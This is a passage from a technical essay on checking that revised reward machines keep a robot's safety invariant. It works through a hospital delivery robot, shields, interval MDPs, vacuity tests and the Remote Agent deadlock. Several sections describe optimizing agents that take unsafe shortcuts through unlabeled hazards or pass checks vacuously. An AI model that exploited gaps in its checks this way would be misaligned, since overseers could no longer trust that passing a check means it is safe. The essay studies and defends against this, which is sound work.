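The factors γ and P(y) shrink the margin for late or rare violations. Suppose a trolley blocks the service passage on one run in 100 just before the robot's fifth move, and a side door there opens into the corridor. If going through the door loses 0.5 at that moment, the margin is 0.9⁴ × 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.003, so a robot that broke the invariant every time it met the trolley would be almost optimal.

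For a robot that runs indefinitely, the margin can be zero even though every optimal policy is safe. The robot can follow an optimal policy for a thousand steps and then enter the corridor, and the delay multiplies its loss by 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰. It needs memory to do this. The margin may be larger for policies that depend only on the current product state, but computing it exactly can be much harder, because the program may have to search for the longest route that never repeats a state.

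### Policies that choose at random

A deterministic policy always picks the same action after the same history. The hospital has only two such policies, so if ε is below 0.122, every deterministic policy within ε of the best is safe. But a policy that takes the corridor with probability x falls only 0.122x short of the best, so however small ε is, some randomized policy within ε of the best sometimes enters the corridor. The same is true in any model where some policy can break the invariant, because an agent can follow that policy with a small probability and an optimal one otherwise.

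For random policies, the engineer therefore has to ask how likely a violation can be. The answer is at most ε divided by the margin. A random policy amounts to drawing a deterministic policy at the start of the run, and every unsafe one it might draw gives up at least the margin. In the hospital, the robot can reach this limit:

| Return given up (ε) | Highest probability of entering the corridor |
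| --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 41% |
| 0.122 | 100% |

In other models the limit can be far too pessimistic, and a linear program like the one for multi-objective model checking gives a closer estimate. Its unknowns are the same expected action counts, discounted. The return is a weighted sum of these counts, so "within ε of the best" becomes a single linear constraint. The program maximises the discounted weight of first entries into tripped states under that constraint. Discounting makes a late violation count for less than its probability. If runs last at most N steps, dividing the result by 0.9^(N − 1) gives a safe upper limit.

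Training with an entropy bonus produces this kind of randomness. With an entropy weight of 1 and a delivery reward of 4, the robot would take the corridor on 47% of runs, because the two routes are worth nearly the same.

### Rewards with room for error

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, look for rewards that still work when the agent doesn't behave exactly as the designer modelled it. In their setting, a "leader" distributes a limited budget of extra rewards, and a "follower" then maximises its own return. Their main application is network security, where a defender places fake hosts to mislead an attacker. The leader's choice of rewards can fail if the follower breaks ties between optimal policies in a way that is bad for the leader, values the rewards slightly differently than the leader assumed, or does not quite maximise its return.

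Their solution keeps the rewards away from any boundary where the follower's best response changes. They prove that such a solution exists if the leader can achieve her best payoff, with ties broken in her favour, without spending the whole budget. They also prove that the leader can be robust to tie-breaking only if such a solution exists. They find one by solving a mixed-integer linear program, which takes exponential time in the worst case.

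For the hospital robot, a delivery reward of 4 is just on the safe side of the boundary. If a programming error reduced the corridor penalty from 1 to 0.87, the corridor route would be worth 2.37 and become optimal. A service door that is sometimes shut could have the same effect.

### The cheapest safe change to a reward

If a revision fails the check, an engineer may want to change its rewards as little as possible. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, turn this into an optimisation problem. The designer lists the admissible actions in each state, and a policy is admissible if it takes only those actions in the states it visits. Given an original reward function R₀, the designer looks for a new one, R, that minimises

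distance(R, R₀) − λ × worst score

on the condition that every deterministic policy within ε of the best under R is admissible. The distance is the square root of the summed squared changes to the rewards. The worst score is the lowest that any of those near-optimal policies achieves under the original rewards, and λ sets how much this matters. A score is a return multiplied by 1 − γ, so with γ at 0.9 a gap of 0.1 in score is a gap of 1 in return.

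In the hospital robot example with a delivery reward of 10, the corridor route is better by 1.195. If the engineer wants the service route to be better by 0.5 and ignores the worst score by setting λ to 0, raising the corridor penalty alone requires a change of 1.695. Spreading small changes over all nine possible moves, with bonuses on the service route and penalties on the corridor route, has the same effect at a distance of only 0.68.

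That calculation is easy because the robot has one safe policy. Larger models can have exponentially many, and the designer has to find the one that is cheapest to make optimal. Banihashem and colleagues prove that even an approximate answer is NP-hard to find, which means that no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. For n pairs of states and actions and any constant p between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish problems whose cheapest solution costs at most some amount ξ from problems whose cheapest solution costs more than

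ξ × √(n¹⁻ᵖ)

With 10,000 pairs and p = 0.1, that factor is about 63. The proof reduces exact cover by 3-sets, the problem of choosing from given groups of three so that each element of a set is covered exactly once, to reward design with λ = 0. It holds for every fixed ε > 0 and every discount factor between 0 and 1.

This result is about designing a reward. Checking a given reward is much easier, because the optimal-policy check, the calculation of D and the linear program for random policies all take polynomial time. Finding a safe reward is hard only when its cost must be low. If cost does not matter, the designer can pick any safe policy and give the agent a large reward for following it.

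The design problem becomes tractable if the agent's actions do not affect what happens next, as with a robot that sorts parcels arriving in a random order. The designer can then treat each state separately, raising the reward for the best admissible action and capping the rewards for the others. Suppose the admissible action has a reward of 3, the forbidden one has a reward of 5, and the required gap in that state is 1. The smallest change that produces this gap raises the first reward to 4.5 and lowers the second to 3.5. This method doesn't apply to the hospital robot, because its choice at the depot determines where it goes.

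For the general case, Banihashem and colleagues propose a local search. It starts from the admissible policy with the best original score and estimates the cost of making that policy optimal. It then forbids one of the policy's actions at a time, finds the best remaining policy, and switches if the total objective improves. They tested it in three gridworlds, with γ at 0.9, λ at 1 and ε at 0.1, against two simpler methods. One always makes the best-scoring admissible policy optimal. The other chooses the admissible policy whose largest single loss is smallest. Lower values are better:

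| Gridworld | Best-scoring policy | Smallest largest loss | Local search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cliff edge | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Hacked action | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass and mud | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

Some of the resulting policies were safe but did less of the task. In the cliff example, the second method produced an agent that moved back and forth between the start and the square below it and never reached the goal. In the second gridworld, the action leading to a goal worth 50 was forbidden because an attacker might hack it. The local search then steered the agent to a goal worth 5 instead of one worth 10, because that required a smaller change to the rewards.

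### Larger penalties

Engineers usually try simpler repairs first. The table applies several of them to the machine with a delivery reward of 10:

| Repair | Service route | Corridor route | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.90 | 7.10 | fails |
| Charge of 3 on entering the corridor | 5.90 | 5.10 | 0.80 |
| Charge of 1, and no reward after entering | 5.90 | −1.00 | 6.90 |
| Charge of 1 at every step from entry, for ever | 5.90 | −10.00 | 15.90 |
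| Shield that blocks the corridor | 5.90 | unavailable | none needed |

Increasing the one-time penalty is the smallest edit, but the penalty needed depends on the environment. Suppose a shortcut delivers at step 3 and enters the corridor at step 1 with probability q. The penalty must then exceed 2.195/q, which is about 22 if q is 0.1 and about 2,200 if q is 0.001, so no single penalty works for every q.

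*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) deals with this by making the reward depend on the probability of the least likely path of n steps. That probability can be as low as bⁿ, where b is the smallest transition probability. If b is 0.1 and n is 6, it is one in a million. *ROSARL* (2023) derives a sufficient penalty from the size of the environment and how much the agent's choice of policy affects its chance of reaching a safe goal. In one of its examples, an agent whose penalty is too small enters the unsafe state to avoid getting stuck elsewhere.

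### When a small penalty is enough

The hospital robot appears to be a counterexample to a theorem in *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that seems to make such calculations unnecessary. According to the theorem, if a safe policy exists, any penalty below the task reward makes every optimal policy as safe as possible. The robot's penalty of −1 is below its other rewards, 0 and 10, yet its only optimal policy uses the corridor.

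The proof values every safe run at the task reward divided by 1 − γ, and every violating run at the penalty divided by 1 − γ. It therefore assumes that every safe step gives the same reward and that a violating run receives the penalty at every step. The robot's machine meets neither condition, but the first is the one that matters, because if every safe step gave the same reward, the robot would gain nothing by entering the corridor and even a one-time penalty would keep it out.

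A permanent penalty can also fail when rewards vary. Suppose a shortcut delivers at step 3, but its only exit leads into the corridor at step 4. With a penalty of 0.1 at every step from step 4 on, the shortcut is worth 8.10 − 0.73 = 7.37, more than the service route's 5.90.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate how large a permanent penalty has to be. In their construction, an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there and pays C at every step. If a violation follows at most H steps after the choice that makes it unavoidable, every optimal policy is safe when

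C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest task rewards. The formula compares the worst possible safe run with an unsafe run that earns r_max at every step before the violation. With rewards between 0 and 10, C must exceed 1.11 for the corridor, where H is 1, and 5.24 for the shortcut, where H is 4. If H were 50, C would have to exceed about 1,930.

The formula assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. If a route delivered at step 3 but had a one in 1,000 chance of ending in the corridor at step 1, C would have to exceed 243, not 1.11. In simulated walking and running tasks, Thomas and colleagues' algorithm achieved competitive returns with fewer violations than the model-free methods they compared it with, but did not eliminate violations.

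### Ranking the invariant above the reward

A lexicographic objective puts safety first and uses the reward only to choose among the safest policies. Raising the delivery reward therefore cannot make the robot go through the corridor. But even a tiny gain in safety outweighs any loss of reward. If every route carried some risk, the robot would accept a far slower delivery to reduce its risk from 0.0010 to 0.0009.

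Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, encode such a ranking in a single reward machine. The agent collects its ordinary reward, but at each step the machine may switch, with a small probability, to a second mode in which the agent earns less until it makes progress on the formula. With suitable settings, every optimal memoryless policy for the combined model satisfies the formula with the highest possible probability and earns an average reward within any chosen distance of the best. In all seven case studies, the learned policy satisfied the formula with probability 1.

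This construction cannot protect G not-c, because it covers only formulas that no finite beginning of a run can violate, such as "deliveries never stop", and a single corridor entry violates G not-c. It also assumes the agent can get from any state to any other. If some policy can keep an invariant with certainty, the engineer can get the same ranking more simply by removing the unsafe actions and maximising reward over the rest.

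### Removing unsafe actions

A shield does this, and it makes the margin irrelevant because even random and badly trained policies stay safe. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) that their shields also interfere as little as possible. They block an action only if a violation could follow in some environment that fits the designer's model.

One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the tank could overflow before the valve may close again.

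The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. If the shield replaces actions, the agent may never learn to avoid the unsafe ones, so the shield has to stay on after training. If an engineer removed it at deployment, safety would again depend on the reward machine.

Some events are beyond any shield's control. *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar, 2022) uses a supervisor, an automaton that disables actions but cannot prevent uncontrollable events such as a breakdown. A supervisor can enforce a requirement exactly if no uncontrollable event can turn an allowed sequence into a forbidden one. A program can test this condition before training.

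In their example, one robot puts items into a buffer that holds a single item, and a second robot empties it. Each robot must deliver an item within five steps of picking it up. If the first robot picks up an item while the buffer is full and the second then breaks down, the first may miss its deadline. The supervisor therefore has to enforce a stricter rule, that the first robot picks up an item only when the buffer is empty. In the hospital with the ramp, a supervisor would have to close the ramp because it could not stop the robot from slipping through the swing door.

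Blocking every action that carries any risk may leave the agent unable to do its task. *RECREG* allows a small total risk and divides it among the steps of a run. It trains a backup policy to be as safe as possible, and lets the agent's chosen action through only if the backup policy could still keep the risk within that step's share. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The total risk must be above zero, so the method suits requirements that tolerate rare violations, but not an invariant that no revision may break.

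## When the model's transitions or probabilities are wrong

The optimal-policy check and most of the repairs rely on a model of the environment. The real hospital may allow steps that the model lacks, lack steps that the model includes, or have different probabilities for the same steps. Only some of the checks remain valid despite these errors.

### Models that allow too much

The usual defence is an over-approximation, a model in which an action taken in any state can lead to every state it could really lead to, and usually to others as well. For example, an engineer who doesn't know whether a door is locked includes the step through it.

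A claim that holds for all of the model's traces also holds for all real traces, because real runs start in the same state as the model's runs and the model allows every real step. If a real trace broke the invariant, the model could produce the same trace, and the check would have found it. A verdict that every policy is safe therefore carries over to the real environment, as do entailment in the model and the safety of a shield or a fixed policy that passed its check. For the same reason, *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) limits its study of modelling errors to transitions that the model lacks, since deleting transitions cannot make a safe system unsafe.

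A model that includes transitions the real system lacks can cause false alarms. If the corridor door is always locked but the model treats it as open, the check can report violations that cannot happen.

The proof does not cover the claim that some successful policy is safe, since closing the service passage could remove the only safe delivery. Nor does it cover the optimal-policy check. Take the robot with a delivery reward of 4, a corridor charge of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. The engineer is unsure whether a door on the service route is open, so the model includes both the 6-step route through the door and a 10-step detour, and lets the robot choose:

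| Route | Return | In the model | In the real building |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Service, 6 steps | 2.362 | yes | no, the door is always shut |
| Service with detour, 10 steps | 1.550 | yes | yes |
| Corridor, 3 steps | 2.240 | yes | yes |

The model passes because its only optimal policy takes the 6-step route. The real building has only some of the model's routes, and its only optimal policy goes through the corridor. Whether a policy is optimal depends on the available alternatives, so removing the best safe behaviour can make an unsafe one optimal.

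An extra transition can have the same effect. If the real corridor has a second door straight into the ward, the route through it takes two steps and is worth −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6, more than the service route.

### A door that is sometimes shut

Wrong probabilities can also change which policy is optimal. Suppose the service door is always open in the verified model, but is really shut with probability q, and the service route then takes 10 steps. The robot cannot see the door from the depot, so it must commit to a route there. The service route is worth

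(1 − q) × 2.362 + q × 1.550 = 2.362 − 0.812q

and the corridor is still worth 2.240. The corridor becomes optimal once q exceeds 0.122 / 0.812, or about 0.15. The numerator is the margin between the two routes in the verified model, so a machine that passes with a small margin tolerates only a small error in q.

The margin also determines how much evidence an engineer needs. The last column below gives the number of trips, all with the door open, that would rule out a dangerous q with 95% confidence:

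| Delivery reward | Corridor is optimal when q exceeds | Trips needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | never | 0 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 19 |
| 4.5 | 0.013 | 223 |

With a delivery reward below about 2.37, the corridor is worth less than even the 10-step detour, so the machine passes for every q.

If the robot could see the door from the depot, the result would be worse. With a delivery reward of 4, it would take the service route when the door was open and the corridor when it was shut, because 2.240 is more than 1.550. Every optimal policy would then break the invariant on a fraction q of runs, however small q was.

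These failures concern an agent that learns in the real building. If the engineer trains the robot in a simulator with an open door and then freezes its policy, the robot keeps taking the service route. It delivers late when the door is shut, but it stays out of the corridor. If the robot continues to learn after deployment, it may learn to enter the corridor.

### Models with parts marked unknown

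Researchers have developed several tools for models that may be wrong, and they cover different errors:

| Tool | Wrong probabilities | Missing transitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three-valued model checking | not applicable, since the model has no probabilities | yes, where someone has marked a gap |
| MDPs with intervals of probabilities | yes, within the intervals | no, unless someone has listed the transition as possible |
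| Robustness to deviations | not applicable, since the model has no probabilities | yes, among the added transitions that the analysis considers |

Three-valued model checking adds the verdict "unknown" to "true" and "false". *Model Checking Partial State Spaces with 3-Valued Temporal Logics* (Bruns and Godefroid, 1999) lets each atomic proposition take any of the three values in each state. It ranks the values, from lowest to highest, as false, unknown, true. "And" takes the lower of its two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" leaves unknown unchanged. G not-c is in effect an "and" of not-c over every moment of every run, so one reachable state where c is true makes it false, even if other values are unknown.

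If nobody has explored part of a system, the program represents the whole unexplored part by one extra state. All propositions are unknown there, and its only transition leads back to itself. Suppose nobody has mapped the area behind the service door. For G not-c, the verdicts are:

- false for the hospital as a whole, because the robot can drive into the corridor by the other route;
- unknown for the policy that takes the service route;
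- true for a policy that keeps the robot at the depot.

Bruns and Godefroid prove that a verdict of true or false holds for every way of filling in the missing information. Their algorithm takes formulas in computation tree logic, a relative of LTL, and in effect checks the model twice. In the pessimistic check, unknown values count against the formula, and if the formula still holds, the verdict is true. In the optimistic check, they count in its favour, and if it still fails, the verdict is false. Otherwise the verdict is unknown. The running time is proportional to the length of the formula times the size of the model.

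An "unknown" result can be overcautious. If c is unknown, then so is "c or not-c", even though it is true whether c is true or false. *Generalized Model Checking* (2000) introduces a stricter semantics that gives "unknown" only if the formula is true in one completion of the model and false in another.

When the verdict is unknown, the checker returns a behaviour that possibly violates the property, as Bernasconi, Menghi and colleagues explain in *From model checking to a temporal proof for partial models*. For the service route, that would be a run through the unmapped door, which shows the engineer where to look.

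The method depends on the engineer knowing where the gaps are. The extra state stands for transitions with unknown destinations, but the engineer must already know that those transitions exist. For transitions that may be missing, Bruns and Godefroid use a separate mark on a state and an action. A claim about every outcome of that action can then be false or unknown, but never true. An engineer who put this mark everywhere could hardly prove anything safe, so in practice people mark only the gaps they suspect. A hazard that no atomic proposition describes is a different problem, because there is nothing to mark as unknown.

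### Intervals of probabilities

An interval MDP gives each transition a lowest and a highest probability instead of a single number. It is a common type of robust MDP, the subject of a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. The calculation treats the uncertainty as an opponent, "nature", who picks the probabilities after the agent acts. In a worst-case calculation, nature minimises the agent's return in three steps:

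1. Give each possible next state its lowest allowed probability.
2. Sort the next states from worst to best for the agent.
3. Hand out the remaining probability in that order, up to each state's limit.

Suppose the engineer knows only that the service door is shut on between 5% and 25% of trips. The service route is worth 2.159 in the worst case, when the door is shut on 25% of trips, and 2.321 in the best case, when it is shut on 5%. The corridor is worth 2.240 in both cases.

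A planner that maximises worst-case return therefore sends the robot through the corridor. "Robust" here means that the return is protected against wrong probabilities, and the planner gets that protection by choosing an unsafe route.

To protect the invariant instead, the optimal-policy check has to undervalue the alternatives and overvalue the action under suspicion. For each state x, the program computes the best worst-case return, V_low(x). For each action a, it computes the highest return that any allowed probabilities could give, Q_high(x, a). It deletes an action only if

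Q_high(x, a) < V_low(x)

and then searches for a violation as before. A deleted action is suboptimal for every choice of probabilities within the intervals, so if the search finds no violation, every optimal policy is safe for all of them. With q between 5% and 25%, the program keeps the corridor and the machine fails. If better data narrowed the range to between 5% and 12%, the service route would be worth at least 2.264, the program would delete the corridor, and the machine would pass. The test can raise false alarms in larger models, because the two bounds may come from probabilities that cannot occur together.

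The worst-case calculation is fast because it lets the probabilities for each state and action vary independently. If one cleaning schedule shuts two doors at once, their probabilities are linked. Suilen and colleagues list even evaluating a single policy with such links as NP-hard in general. Ignoring the link is safe, but it widens the bounds.

Interval MDPs mainly deal with wrong probabilities. In the survey's definition, a transition with a lower limit of zero must also have an upper limit of zero, so every model within the intervals has the same possible transitions. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) calls such interval MDPs stable, and also studies unstable ones, in which nature can remove a transition by giving it probability zero.

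Whether the lower limit on a transition's probability is zero can decide whether a task can be guaranteed. Suppose a robot waits for a lift that arrives at each step with a probability between 0.001 and 0.5. The lift is certain to arrive eventually, whatever values the probability takes within that range. If the lower limit is 0, the probability could be 0 at every step, so the lift might never arrive and the guaranteed probability of delivery is 0.

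For stable models, the states from which a formula is achievable with probability 1 can be found exactly as in an ordinary MDP, in time polynomial in the size of the model and of a suitable automaton. For unstable models, the problem becomes a game against nature and is 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL formulas. Bahmani and colleagues ran their algorithms for stable models on drone and spacecraft benchmarks, the largest with nearly 15 million transitions.

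Models learned from an agent's experience are naturally stable because every transition the agent has observed gets a positive probability. This makes the analysis easier, but the model may omit transitions the agent has never observed. The probability intervals for the observed transitions can then be correct even though the only way to violate the invariant is through a transition the model omits.

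### How far an environment may deviate

Another approach is to add transitions to the environment model and find out when the system violates a safety property. Meira-Góes and colleagues call a set of added transitions a deviation, and they define a controller's robustness as the largest deviations under which it still satisfies the property. These limits are computed, whereas a designer writes a GR(1) assumption in advance.

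Their main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw caused overdoses, several of them fatal. A turntable must rotate a part called the flattener into place before the machine fires an X-ray beam. In the normal workflow, the operator chooses X-ray or electron mode, presses "enter", waits for the "beam ready" message and fires. Ordinary model checking finds no violation when this workflow is used as the environment.

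The robustness analysis shows that the machine also tolerates an operator who presses "enter" repeatedly. But if the operator selects electron mode, presses the "up" key, changes to X-ray and then fires quickly, the beam can start before the flattener is in place. The older Therac-20 had hardware interlocks that prevented this, and it was strictly more robust in the analysis. Meira-Góes and colleagues then changed the model of the Therac-25's software so that it ignored the keyboard until the turntable was in position. That made it as robust as the Therac-20.

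The number of possible deviations grows very quickly with the size of the model. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (Shih, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a factory cell with one machine and a buffer that holds one part. The model has 6 states, 3 actions and 7 transitions. Another 101 transitions could be added, in 2¹⁰¹ different combinations. Most make no physical sense, such as those in which the machine outputs parts it never received.

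Shih and colleagues therefore asked language models to list the physically feasible additions and checked every subset of the list. For the factory cell, GPT-5.2 listed 18 transitions, and the controller tolerated 15 of them together. One it did not tolerate was a failed unloading, in which the part stays in the buffer but the controller registers it as removed and admits another, so the buffer overflows.

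The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the list of transitions. For a communication protocol with 2,048 conceivable transitions, GPT-5.2 listed 16 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed 168. Only 5 were on both lists. The researchers judged 60 of Claude's transitions feasible, so GPT-5.2 had missed at least 55. The subset check on Claude's longer list did not finish within 24 hours.

Both analyses keep the controller fixed. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) also keeps it fixed, and uses simulations to search for small deviations that make a trained agent violate a requirement. This search can find a failure but cannot prove that there is none. If an agent will train on a revised reward machine, the deviation may also change its policy, as the shut door does. For such an agent, the comparable measure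 is the largest model error at which the optimal-policy check still passes. With a delivery reward of 4, that is a q of about 0.15.

### When a tiny probability changes the answer

More data would narrow an interval, but data alone cannot show that a transition is impossible. Alur and colleagues give an example in their work on discounted LTL. An agent starts in a safe state and must stay there for ever. At each step it takes action a or action b. There are two possible worlds:

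| | Chance of leaving the safe state by a | Chance of leaving by b | Best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World 1 | 0 | δ | always a |
| World 2 | δ | 0 | always b |

Always choosing a succeeds with probability 1 in world 1. In world 2 the probability of success is 0, however small δ is, because the agent takes the risk infinitely often and is certain to fail eventually.

No number of samples fixed in advance can distinguish the two worlds. If the agent makes N trials, δ might be 0.01/N. The agent would then have at least a 99% chance of seeing no failure from either action in all N trials, in which case the two worlds would look identical.

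Discounted LTL has no such jump. With a discount factor of 0.9 and δ at 0.001, always taking the risky action has an expected score of about 0.991 out of 1. A policy that is certain to break the invariant eventually therefore counts as near-optimal.

The verdict of the optimal-policy check can jump in the same way. Suppose the service route has a one in a million chance of taking the robot into the corridor. The expected returns hardly change, so the service route remains optimal and the program deletes the same actions. But the search now reaches a tripped state, so the verdict changes from safe to unsafe. A large margin protects the comparison of returns against small errors in the probabilities, but it doesn't protect the verdict against a missing transition, even a very improbable one.

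*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) proves a general version of this result. It constructs pairs of MDPs that differ in only two transitions, and shows that the number of samples any algorithm needs to find a near-optimal policy for both depends on an unknown transition probability. The result covers every LTL formula except those that can always be decided within a fixed number of steps, such as "no corridor in the first 20 steps".

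The usual remedy is to assume a lower bound on the probability of every transition that exists. According to *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022), even infinite data cannot verify an LTL formula without such a bound. If every possible outcome of an action has a probability of at least 0.01, for example, an outcome that has not occurred in 459 trials can be ruled out with 99% confidence. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) uses a similar but more conservative bound on the number of samples to work out which transitions an MDP has.

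But the lower bound is an assumption about transitions nobody has seen. If the service door jams once in 100,000 trips, the assumed bound of 0.01 is false, and 459 trips will almost certainly not include a jam.

### The Remote Agent

A NASA experiment shows how a sound formal check can miss a fault outside its model. The Remote Agent, an AI system, controlled the spacecraft Deep Space 1 during a short trial in May 1999. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how researchers verified part of the system two years earlier.

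The study examined the Executive, which carried out plans by running many tasks at once. To prevent conflicts, such as one task turning a camera on while another turned it off, each task had to lock any condition it controlled. A monitoring program slept until something changed, then compared the locks with the spacecraft's actual state.

Reducing about 3,000 lines of program code to a 500-line model of the locking operations, with a limited number of tasks, took about 12 person-weeks. The model checker SPIN then tested whether every task releases all its locks before it ends, and whether every task that relies on a locked condition stops if that condition fails.

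The researchers found five errors using SPIN, four of which broke one of the properties. In one of these, the monitoring program checked for new events and went to sleep if it found none, so it missed any event that arrived between the two steps. They proposed making the two steps uninterruptible.

The Remote Agent took control in flight on the morning of May 17, 1999. By 7 a.m. the next day it had achieved 70% of its objectives, but the Executive had stopped because two of its tasks were each waiting for an event that only the other could produce. The cause was the same gap between checking and sleeping, in a different part of the software. More than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground had not triggered the deadlock because it required unlikely timing. The flight team found the fault that day, and a second run that Friday completed the remaining objectives.

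The 1997 model could not have contained this fault, because programmers wrote the faulty code after the verification had ended. The verification was also a trial of the method, not an attempt to certify the whole system. Even for the code it covered, a clean result would not have shown that the program was correct. Every error in the model was also an error in the program, but the researchers had simplified the code informally, without proving that the simplifications preserved errors, and they acknowledged that some might have been lost. The model was therefore not a proven over-approximation of the program.

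After the flight, some of the researchers tried to find the fault without being told where it was. They picked out about 700 lines of suspicious code, partly because they resembled the error from 1997. They modelled the code over a weekend, and the model checker found the deadlock.

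## When the model has no proposition for the hazard

A model can have every transition and probability right and still miss a hazard. An invariant can only forbid what some atomic proposition describes, and the check depends on that proposition being attached to the right states. Toro Icarte and colleagues define the propositions as events that the agent can detect, and a labelling function supplies all of the reward machine's input. Their machine can end the coffee task when the agent steps on a decoration, but only because the designers included a proposition for decorations.

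### Four ways to pass the check and still be unsafe

Suppose the hospital opens a new wing, and someone revises the robot's task so that it delivers to a ward there. The reward machine still gives a reward of 1 for delivery and −1 for entering a sterile area (c), with a discount factor of 0.9. The map of the new wing has no areas labeled c.

| Route to the new ward | Trace in the model | Return |
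| --- | --- | --- |
| Service passage, 6 steps | {p}, {}, {}, {}, {}, {}, {d} | 0.590 |
| Past a fire exit, 5 steps | {p}, {}, {}, {}, {}, {d} | 0.656 |
| Through a preparation room, 4 steps | {p}, {}, {}, {}, {d} | 0.729 |

On the route past the fire exit, the robot stops to wait for a lift and blocks the exit. No proposition describes this, so the trace would be the same if the robot waited somewhere harmless. A formula has the same truth value on identical traces, so no invariant written with p, d and c can forbid one kind of waiting and allow the other. The designer could still penalize the robot for stopping there, because the general form of reward machine can base rewards on the environment's states and actions, but the invariant still could not detect the blocked exit.

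The preparation room is sterile, but the person who drew the map forgot to label it. With the right label, the robot would incur the penalty at step 2 and the return would be −0.9 + 0.729 = −0.171. Without it, the invariant check misses the violation and no penalty applies, so this route has the highest return of the three. A shield computed from the same map would also let the robot in. Every policy counts as safe in this model, so the revision passes even the strictest test of the robot's behaviour.

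The robot's detectors can also make mistakes even when the map is right. Suppose the robot has to search the wing for its medicine, and its camera falsely reports a pickup on 1% of steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report in 60 steps is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. A false report moves the reward machine to "carrying medicine", and the robot drives to the ward with nothing on board. Similarly, if the detectors miss c, the invariant's automaton stays in "clean" after a real violation.

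Finally, an invariant can pass because the model never reaches the situation the invariant covers. Let a mean that a fire alarm is sounding and s that the robot is standing still. If the hospital adds the invariant G (a → s) but no alarm ever sounds in the model, the formula holds for every policy, including one that would drive the robot through an evacuation.

### Why revisions expose untested labels

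People choose propositions with a particular task in mind, and they find labelling mistakes mostly in the places the robot visits for that task. In the original hospital, the service route visits seven of the nine places. Raising the delivery reward to 10 sends the robot through the corridor and the lobby, where the labels had never been tested in daily operation.

Optimisation adds to the problem. A hazard without a label carries no penalty, so an agent that learns well will take a shortcut that passes through it.

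Detectors can also become less trustworthy without any change to the hardware. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* uses Bayes' rule to work out how far to believe a report. In its example, a detector reports coffee 99% of the time when coffee is there and stays silent 99% of the time when it is not. Coffee is at 2 of 108 squares, so the probability that a report is true is only

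(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) = 0.65

If a revision takes the same detector to a place where the event occurs at one location in 1,000, the probability falls to 0.09.

An engineer can still find the states that a revision newly leads to. The optimal-policy check already lists every state that an optimal policy can reach, so the engineer can remove those that were reachable under the old version and inspect the rest before training.

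### Detecting vacuous passes

Model-checking researchers call a pass vacuous if part of the formula played no role in it. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives Beer and colleagues' definition: a formula is vacuous in one of its parts if replacing that part with any other formula leaves the verdict unchanged.

For G (a → s), a program only has to replace s with "false", because no formula is harder to satisfy. The new formula, G (a → false), means the alarm never sounds. The hospital model satisfies it, so the original pass was vacuous. The test takes one extra run of the model checker. A later definition, trace vacuity, is more general, and detecting it for LTL is in the same complexity class as model checking.

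The replacement test does not work for G not-c. In the new wing c is false everywhere, so the invariant passes because no state could violate it. But replacing c with "true" gives G false, which fails, so the pass does not count as vacuous under the definition. A simpler test, searching the whole model for a reachable state in which c is true, does catch the problem. *A Practical Approach to Coverage in Model Checking*, by Chockler, Kupferman and colleagues, describes similar sanity checks in the verification tool FormalCheck, which looks for enabling conditions that never occur and tracks variable values that the verification never used. A report that c is never true in a hospital wing should make an engineer suspect the map. But if the map marked one other sterile room correctly, the report would disappear and the preparation room would go unnoticed.

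The engineer should run these tests on a revised reward machine twice, once over the whole model and once over only the states that optimal policies visit. If an alarm can never sound anywhere in the model, the model has a gap. If alarms sound only in states that no optimal policy visits, the optimal-policy check has not tested how the robot responds to an alarm, and a slightly suboptimal robot might encounter one.

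*Bounded Loops* (2026) describes vacuity checking as a standard step in commercial model checkers, but reports that nothing equivalent exists for the hand-written tests that software uses to accept or reject an AI agent's work. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues caution that some definitions of vacuity need computationally intensive algorithms, and that users do not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. For example, a rule about lifts passes vacuously in a building without any, and this does not need fixing.

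### Changing labels to see what the invariant notices

Vacuity tests change the formula, while coverage tests change the model. Hoskote, Kam and colleagues (1999) observed in *Coverage estimation for symbolic model checking* that even exhaustive model checking misses a bug that violates none of the checked properties. Their measure flips the value of one proposition in one state and repeats the check. The property covers that state if it now fails. Otherwise, the proposition's value in that state did not affect the result.

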